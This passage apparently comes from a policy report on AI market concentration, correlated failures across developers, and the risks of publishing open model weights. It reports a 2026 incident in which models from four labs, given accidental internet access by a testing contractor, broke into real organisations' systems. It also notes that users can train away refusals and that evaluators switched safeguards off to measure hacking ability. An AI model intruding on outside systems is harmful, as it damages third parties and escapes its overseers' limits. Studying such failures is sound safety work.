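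| Profit on each customer, after running costs | Small, because rivals match every price cut | Large enough to pay for the next training run |

In 2025, the sixfold price difference and the loyalty of OpenRouter's customers pointed towards an oligopoly. By mid-2026, those customers had moved to open models in large numbers, which is evidence against one. The purchases of big companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test, but their contracts are private. If those companies also switched whenever a cheaper model matched their current one, the case for a lasting oligopoly would be much weaker.

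In Gahntz's Brent Crude scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only a few giant companies can afford to build them. In the Generic AI scenario, many companies can compete. One could distinguish the two by counting the new developers that reach the frontier without a giant's backing. DeepSeek and Moonshot have come within months of the frontier using far less computing power than the leaders, which supports Generic AI for models just behind it. At the frontier itself, the same few American companies have held the top places since 2024, though their order has changed, and the cost of joining them keeps growing. In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, the best model for law would come from one company and the best for chemistry from another, so a single index like Epoch's would become less useful.

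One scenario could also lead to another. If models became interchangeable, prices would fall, and the developers' shares would probably fall too, since Gahntz finds that only the Big AI scenario justifies their present value. OpenAI and Anthropic might then be unable to raise enough money to meet their commitments, and richer companies could buy them, leaving fewer producers than before prices fell. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that help in most of the scenarios, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public money for AI. These measures would be easier to pass while there were still several independent developers to support them.

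## Do several developers fail independently of one another?

Having several developers protects against a single point of failure only if they don't all fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the Windows worms depends on this, and so does the hope that one developer's sound system could make up for another's bad one.

Suppose each of four developers has a 20 per cent chance of failing, for example by releasing a model with a dangerous flaw. If the failures are independent, all four fail 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, of the time. Now suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a popular safety test that misses the flaw. Let c be the chance that the shared cause strikes, and q the chance that a developer fails anyway when it doesn't. Each developer's total risk is then c + (1 − c)q, and the chance that all n developers fail is

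c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If a shared cause makes all four developers fail with probability c, and each otherwise fails independently with probability q, the chance that all four fail is c + (1 − c)q⁴. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this formula for groups of models that all get the same question wrong. When each developer fails 20 per cent of the time in total and c is 10 per cent, q is 11.1 per cent. All four then fail together about 10 per cent of the time, more than 60 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

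| Developers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

With a shared cause of failure, adding a second developer provides almost all the protection, and no number of developers can bring the risk that they all fail below 10 per cent. But the shared cause also lowers the chance that at least one of the four fails from 59 to 44 per cent, and that chance matters more if one bad system is enough to ruin everyone.

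### Why everyone might choose the same system

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a comparable disaster.

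In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining person on its list. A firm can have its own recruiter draw up the list, or use an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but gives every firm the same list. The firm that chooses first does better with the algorithm. If both use it, however, the other firm has to take the next name on the same list, even though its own recruiter might have noticed someone better.

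Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter overlooks an excellent applicant 30 per cent of the time and an algorithm does so 20 per cent of the time. Two firms whose recruiters err independently will both overlook her 9 per cent of the time, but that rises to 20 per cent if both firms use the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for some levels of accuracy, each firm is better off adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

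The proof needs two conditions. When two independent lists disagree about the best applicant, the first applicant on either list must be better, on average, than the second on that list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's list is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking don't meet the first condition, and in one of them sharing an algorithm does no harm. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' total benefit falls by about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, each firm's benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

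Later work gives less reason to worry about monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the losses in a similar hiring market and concludes that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find that some common objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive. Raghavan also co-wrote the original paper.

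A loss of 4 per cent would matter much less to AI safety than a rare disaster that struck every developer at once. But the hiring model suggests how developers could become vulnerable to such a disaster without colluding. Each has a reason to copy whichever training method works best, and none earns anything by using a different method in case that one fails.

### How often models make the same mistakes

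*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. The paper used results from HELM, a Stanford collection of tests, for 71 models and 14,042 questions with four choices each. When both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

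Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. They also found that a model grading other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. This weakens the argument that rival developers will expose each other's faults, at least if they use their own models to look for them.

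The studies that followed in 2026 mostly measured how closely models' errors were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated). If n models have an average correlation of ρ, combining their answers is about as useful as combining n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates.

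| Task | What was combined | Correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | Six frontier models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Forecasting 568 events | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Rough estimates | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so by the same formula, three human forecasters are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. The models' training data may have included the answers to some of the forecasting questions, but removing those questions left the correlation almost unchanged.

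Having several companies helps surprisingly little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were only 2 percentage points more likely to share a wrong answer on HELM, and 7 points more likely on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two of the 2026 papers compared error correlations within and between companies:

| Task | Same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|
| General questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
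| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |

Better models don't always make more similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini performed best, yet their errors had a correlation of only 0.12, while the errors of eight weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This result may depend heavily on the task.

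Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system combines the results so that one team's mistake does no harm. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that such programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few types of mistake caused most of the joint failures. Programmers with the same training or reference books tend to misread a problem in the same way.

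The failures of AI models that write code are also correlated. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining three programs from different models produced 43 per cent of the reliability improvement expected if failures were independent, and combining five produced 44 per cent. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent. Using different models therefore helped, but less than half as much as their number would suggest.

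### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models may also fail together because a question is hard. Suppose two models always answer easy questions correctly and each have an independent 50 per cent chance of answering a hard one correctly. If half the questions are hard, each model is right 75 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent across all the questions, both would be wrong on 25 per cent of 25 per cent, or 6.25 per cent. Instead, both are wrong on 12.5 per cent, though neither has influenced the other and they have no flaw in common.

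Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of results that Kim and colleagues had used, this time estimating how hard each question was. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so in the later one he is partly correcting his own earlier research.

But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real similarity between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. The similarity reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which had answered those questions correctly. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of chance can explain away any pattern of agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process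 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a different baseline, in which the other models' errors are used to estimate how likely a model is to choose each wrong answer.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know whether all its suppliers' systems could fail at once shouldn't adjust for task difficulty, because a task too hard for every system is just as dangerous as a flaw they all share. If the government wants to know whether more varied developers would help, it should adjust for difficulty, because variety helps little with a problem that no developer can solve.

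Chen measured the unadjusted rate directly by testing 67 models from 21 companies. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a calculation based on the correlation between each pair of models had predicted 2.3 per cent. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the choices, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions, probably because none could succeed by guessing. Chen's paper is a company preprint with one author, and it relies on a small number of joint failures. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure.

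### Similar answers to open questions

Models can give similar answers even to requests that have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as writing a motto or an advertisement, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used software to score how close the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request scored between 71 and 82 per cent on average. When the models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

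Jiang and colleagues note, for reference, that random pairs of answers scored only 10 to 20 per cent for similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. They found that pairs of answers to the same request expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored about 70 per cent. Ordinary pairs of answers to one request scored above 80 per cent two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some real similarity remained.

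Neither paper compares the models with people, who have also described time as a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the people they paid had used AI. Two models can also write the same motto and have quite different flaws, so this research is weaker evidence about safety than the studies of errors.

### Where shared failures come from

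Most developers train their models on much the same public web pages. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from different companies tended to miss the same obscure brands but recommended different ones from among those they did find. The paper attributes the shared omissions to similar sources and the different recommendations partly to later training. If this holds more generally, a developer can give its model a distinctive character without correcting the gaps that model shares with others.

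Developers may also train their models on text that other models wrote, either deliberately because it is cheap or accidentally because the web is full of it. One model's mistake can then spread to competing models. Jiang and colleagues suggest both shared data and AI-written text as possible causes of the similarity they found, but they couldn't test either because companies keep their training data secret.

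Shared chips, shared cloud services and cross-holdings cause a different type of failure. A blockade of Taiwan, a fault at a cloud company or a financial failure that spread between firms could interrupt several developers' work at once, but none of these would make their models dangerous in the same way.

### Four companies and one contractor

In 2026 a shared contractor caused a series of incidents that at first looked unrelated. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, tests models' hacking abilities for the leading developers. It typically tells a model to attack a target inside an isolated environment, according to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In several tests a configuration error gave models access to the internet, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organisations' systems.

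Meta disclosed its case in early August and blamed its testing partner (Moon, 2026, *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*). An Irregular spokesperson said that the three companies had suffered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether other clients had too (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue, and that it had told them in late July. The four developers disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

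These announcements all stem from one contractor's mistake, so they don't count as four independent failures. Constantin argues that the incidents are better evidence of how the companies managed a supplier than of what their models can do. The models had orders to attack and believed they were in a simulation, so they were doing what the exercise required.

Yet the contractor's mistake doesn't explain everything. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Four companies had trained their models separately, and none of that training prevented the break-ins. The models might share a weakness, but this is hard to judge without knowing how many others had the same access and left outside systems alone. The weakness would be much more common if 4 out of 5 models with that access broke in than if 4 out of 40 did.

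Sharing a contractor can also help developers, because a single warning or repair can reach all of them. They could keep some of that benefit and still reduce the risk by using two evaluators with different methods. If each evaluator independently misses a dangerous flaw 10 per cent of the time, both miss it 1 per cent of the time.

### What to measure instead of counting companies

Two developers with little in common can be safer than four that share a lot. In the example at the start of this section, four developers each had a total risk of 20 per cent, 10 points of it shared, and all four failed together 10 per cent of the time. Two developers with the same total risk, but only 2 points of it shared, both fail 5.3 per cent of the time. Regulators who want independence should therefore ask where developers get their data, whose models they learn from, who tests their systems and which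 suppliers they could not replace.

Differences in capability may also affect how independently models fail. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a frontier model and an open-weight one had a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. A weaker model may therefore catch mistakes that a frontier rival would repeat. But it also makes more mistakes, and the most independent group of judges did not always produce the most accurate majority decision.

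The correlation between pairs of developers is not enough to measure the risk that all of them will fail. In the opening example it is 0.44, and any two developers fail together 11.1 per cent of the time. If there is instead no single shared cause, but the difficulty of building a safe system varies by degrees from one generation of AI to the next, each developer's average risk and the correlation between pairs can stay the same. Yet for one such pattern of difficulty, all four developers fail only 5.9 per cent of the time. With twenty developers, the chance that all fail is 10 per cent with the shared cause and 1.2 per cent with this varying difficulty. Chen proves that no calculation from pairs can determine how often three or more models fail together.

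Counting joint failures directly is more useful. Evaluators would give every developer's model the same safety tests, publish the result of each test and count how often all the models failed the same test. Kim and colleagues similarly want the organisations that run leaderboards to track how closely models' errors correlate. Safety tests would have to cover behaviour such as breaking into outside systems or hiding a loyalty, since models that get the same mathematics problems wrong won't necessarily misbehave together.

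Showing that joint failures are rare would take many tests. Chen found none in 130 multiple-choice questions, but the true rate could still have been almost 3 per cent. To be reasonably confident that it was below 0.1 per cent, evaluators would need about 3,000 varied tests with no joint failures. More than one organisation should design the tests, because a mistake in a shared test could make every model look safe.

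## Do open models reduce concentration at an acceptable risk?

Outsiders could run many of these tests themselves if developers published their models' weights. But whether open models spread power is a separate question from whether they are safe enough to publish. A model could weaken a monopoly and still be too dangerous to release, and a harmless model might not weaken it at all.

### What a downloaded model gives its user

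*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) examines the benefits and risks of publishing a model's weights. Its 25 authors include Narayanan and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open release.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a developer. It can also alter the model, for example to answer medical questions that the developer would have blocked. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Developers of closed models also regularly retire old ones, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

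Having a copy also protects users from sudden changes in government policy. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 model, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A month later, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that American restrictions on advanced models were making businesses more interested in open ones. Officials could not enforce an order like the Commerce Department's against copies that customers had already downloaded. A newspaper under a repressive government could therefore keep using its copy, but so could terrorists.

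Many people who can download a large model can't afford to run it. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Caixin Global (2026). If each parameter takes one byte and a data-centre chip can hold 200 gigabytes, storing the model takes 14 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost $560,000 before electricity and staff. Most users will therefore rent the model from a cloud company. They can switch to another host if the price rises, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing power.

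Training a successor costs even more. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of chip time at 2024 rental prices, and frontier models now cost far more. Open developers also lack the records of users' conversations that closed developers can use to improve their models. Open models therefore do more to limit the leaders' prices than to spread control over how the technology develops.

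### Who decides whether to publish

A developer that publishes one model can keep the next one private. Meta became known for open AI through its Llama models. In April 2026 it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark*, and did not release the new model's weights. Companies that had built products on Llama still had their copies, but Meta offered them no open successor. In August Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the US government to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to start or stop giving models away as its strategy changes.

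Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* similarly complains that American developers in general publish models irregularly and without any obligation to continue, so businesses can't plan around the next release and many choose Chinese models instead. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. These start-ups avoid relying on the leading American developers, but they rely on companies that answer to the Chinese government for their next upgrade.

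### How to measure what a release adds

A dangerous model doesn't necessarily add much danger. If a model explains how to pick a lock, but so do a thousand videos, publishing it makes burglary little easier. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating this added danger, or marginal risk. They apply them to software that searches automatically for security flaws:

| Step | What to establish | Their answer in early 2024 |
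|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state agencies would search for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already have free tools, and one good flaw is enough for them |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the damage | Organisations use several layers of protection, search for flaws themselves and reward people who report them |
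| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well defenders could adapt | Language models improve defenders' tools too, and defenders know their own systems better |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't greatly favour attackers |

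Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier for unskilled people to produce, and many of the models could run on a phone, so nobody could realistically suppress them. The paper also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies it assessed had left out or only partly completed some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk. It adds that those studies may still be right, but they don't by themselves show that open models increase the risk.

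The framework doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Its results also depend heavily on the baseline. If a regulator compares each new model with the best open model already available, every release may look nearly harmless, even though ten releases that each raised the risk by 2 per cent would together raise it by 22 per cent. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, or with what would happen if the developer sold access and kept the weights.

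### A release nobody can undo

A developer that underestimates the danger of a closed model can add a filter, ban some customers or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often train it to stop refusing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and found signs that it was harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open models. But CAISI also noted that people who run their own copies can get around the safeguards.

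Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model will help attackers do $1 billion of damage a year. If the developer sells access and withdraws the model after six months, the expected damage is $25 million. If it publishes the weights and copies remain useful to attackers for four years, the expected damage is $200 million. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before selling access. The difference in expected damage is smaller if attackers could steal the closed model or get similar help elsewhere.

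### Hacking: four to seven months behind

In July 2026, AISI reported how far two leading Chinese open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking. It tested them on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated network attacks. The main simulation has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best models from February. In the simulations, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for those released between January and September 2025. Seven months understates V4-Pro's lag on the main simulation, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier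 for hacking.

Neither open model had matched Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that AISI considered among the largest advances in hacking it had seen. The gap could widen again if open developers take longer to copy those advances. Kimi K3 provided an early test. The British and American institutes examined it together, and published the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some of the scores more precisely:

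| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in Chrome into attacks | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that an attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 at that price would cost about $1,000.

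Real attacks would be harder because the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. The model also started with access to the network. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about the true success rate, which could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

In another respect, the comparison understates what Kimi K3 offers attackers who can't get around the American models' safeguards. The institutes switched those safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

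The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other work because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Few of those answers would be about hacking, since Anthropic blocks such requests. If so, a closed developer's filters may also limit what other models learn from its model's answers. But Moonshot denies copying Claude, and it might have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

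These results change the answer at the fourth step of the marginal-risk framework. In 2024 there was no known case of attackers successfully using open models to find flaws. Attacking a network is a somewhat different threat, but in government tests an open model has now broken into a small, badly defended network by itself. There is also new evidence for the fifth step, because Hugging Face used open models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder. The extra risk may still be small for an organisation with good security staff, but it is harder to call it low for a school that hasn't updated its software in years.

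### Can a beginner make a virus?

A would-be bioterrorist needs practical laboratory skills as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners acquire them. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks, most of them steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

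Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had more people reach the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

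The trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. Participants also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. These steps would make a real attempt harder, and AI might or might not help with them.

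The trial used only closed models, but with their safety classifiers switched off, which made them more like open models. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to six months, the trial is a reasonable guide to what the best open models could do for beginners around the start of 2026. It provides little evidence about later models, or about trained biologists, who are better at spotting an AI's mistakes. The evidence gives some support for publishing models as capable as those of mid-2025, but a developer that wants to publish a much more capable one needs a new trial.

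### Kimi K3 and the industry's letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported concern in Washington as Chinese open models gained users abroad. On 22 July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from using. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to TechRadar. He warned of sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the foreign firms on it.

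On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft replied with an open letter (Fortune, 2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. The companies concede that a developer loses control of published weights, but reply that outsiders can also steal or misuse closed models. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

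The letter began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August. They include Meta, Amazon, Google, SpaceX and OpenAI, which joined after publication. Anthropic is not on the list. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models, and thinks the worry about such limits was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

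Most of the signatories had something to gain. Open models bring more business to Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, and to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out the computers that run them. Start-ups get cheap models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in the start-ups. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, but they gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

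Anthropic had a commercial reason not to sign. It sells access to closed models, one of which Moonshot had allegedly copied, and sanctions might have weakened a cheaper competitor. It may also have had safety reasons. Amazon and Google signed even though they own parts of Anthropic, so a company's investments don't always predict its position. The US government wanted to protect American companies' revenue and slow a Chinese rival.

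Many of the defenders in the letter's argument need access to a capable model but not to its weights. Publishing the weights helps most when a defender can't send its data to another company, or when a closed model refuses to analyse an attack. The companies also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for a product a company can recall, but published weights can't be recalled after a harm has been demonstrated.

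The government's case had a different gap, because punishing Moonshot for copying Fable would protect Anthropic's property but wouldn't stop a company from publishing an equally dangerous model it had trained without copying.

### What governments have done since

In June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). TechInformed reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence despite the threats.

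In November the US government restricted chip exports instead. Controls that took effect on the 19th require licences to ship the best AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Four days later the government moved to add two companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, which it suspected of diverting chips to China, and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese developer of open models. Alibaba called the listing a mistake, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. These measures may slow the training of future models, but they don't stop anyone from downloading existing ones. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers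 to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

China may restrict its own open models first. In October its government proposed export controls on advanced AI. The draft's thresholds include 10^26 calculations for training, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models, Shivam reports. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. Weights that are already public would be exempt, and Chinese companies could still sell access over the internet. The commerce ministry promised immediate clearance for open-source technologies once companies file the paperwork, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

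If the final rules let officials refuse clearance, start-ups that adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on a few American companies will depend on a Chinese ministry's approval for their next model. Other governments see open models as a way to become more independent. Canada's 2026 strategy describes them as an alternative to relying on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Chatham House urges Britain not to copy any American ban, which would hurt British firms that can't afford the leading American models.

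### Between publishing and withholding

Developers could sell access to a model first and publish its weights later. The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, antitrust law would let them cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Customers would know when to expect the next open model, which Meta's policy changes made impossible.

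Delaying the release of an open model is justified if defenders use the time to fix flaws in their systems. If they fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 41 per cent after five months and 72 per cent after a year. But if another developer publishes an equally capable model after five months, the other seven months of delay will do little good. Regulators would therefore need to know how quickly organisations repair their systems and how soon a comparable open model is likely to appear.

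Staged access means giving a model to selected users before everyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to defend their systems. Staged access works best when the developer runs the model itself. Meta first tried to limit who could get the original Llama's weights, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release to show that such limits are hard to enforce. If 200 organisations receive a copy and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent.

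To justify staged access, a developer should be able to show that the chosen users fix more flaws than they would have without it, and that copies of the model don't leak. It should also publish how it chooses those users. Otherwise it could favour its partners and leave their competitors exposed, which would add to its market power.

A government could instead allow open release of any model below a certain level of capability. China's draft uses size, computing power and rankings, which are easier to check than danger but only loosely related to it. A limit on computing power also becomes weaker each year as training gets more efficient. Tests of dangerous abilities would measure the danger more directly. If the limit were completing AISI's main simulated attack, GLM-5.2 could be released openly but Kimi K3 could not.

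Ten attempts are too few for such a test, though. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten and passing as safe. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. They should also test versions with the safeguards trained away and with extra training in hacking or biology, since attackers can make those versions. A capability threshold is worth having if results on these tests predict what attackers can do against real defences, but nobody has yet shown this for the simulated network.

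The Manhattan Institute thinks a narrow range of models is both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The current evidence fits that view better for models several months behind the frontier than for the newest ones, because defenders have had time to prepare and attackers can often get similar help elsewhere. But an American threshold for publication wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, those chokepoints would have to come before publication, such as the supply of training chips or Beijing's decision on whether to let the model leave the country.

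## Does competition weaken safety, and may rivals coordinate?

A developer that withholds a model from publication or sale may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In the race model described earlier, this pressure leads teams to cut precautions. It is harder to tell whether real companies do the same, because there is no AI monopolist to compare them with. Events in 2026 provided evidence on both sides and led several developers to propose slowing down together, which competition law may forbid.

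### A weaker promise and several pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

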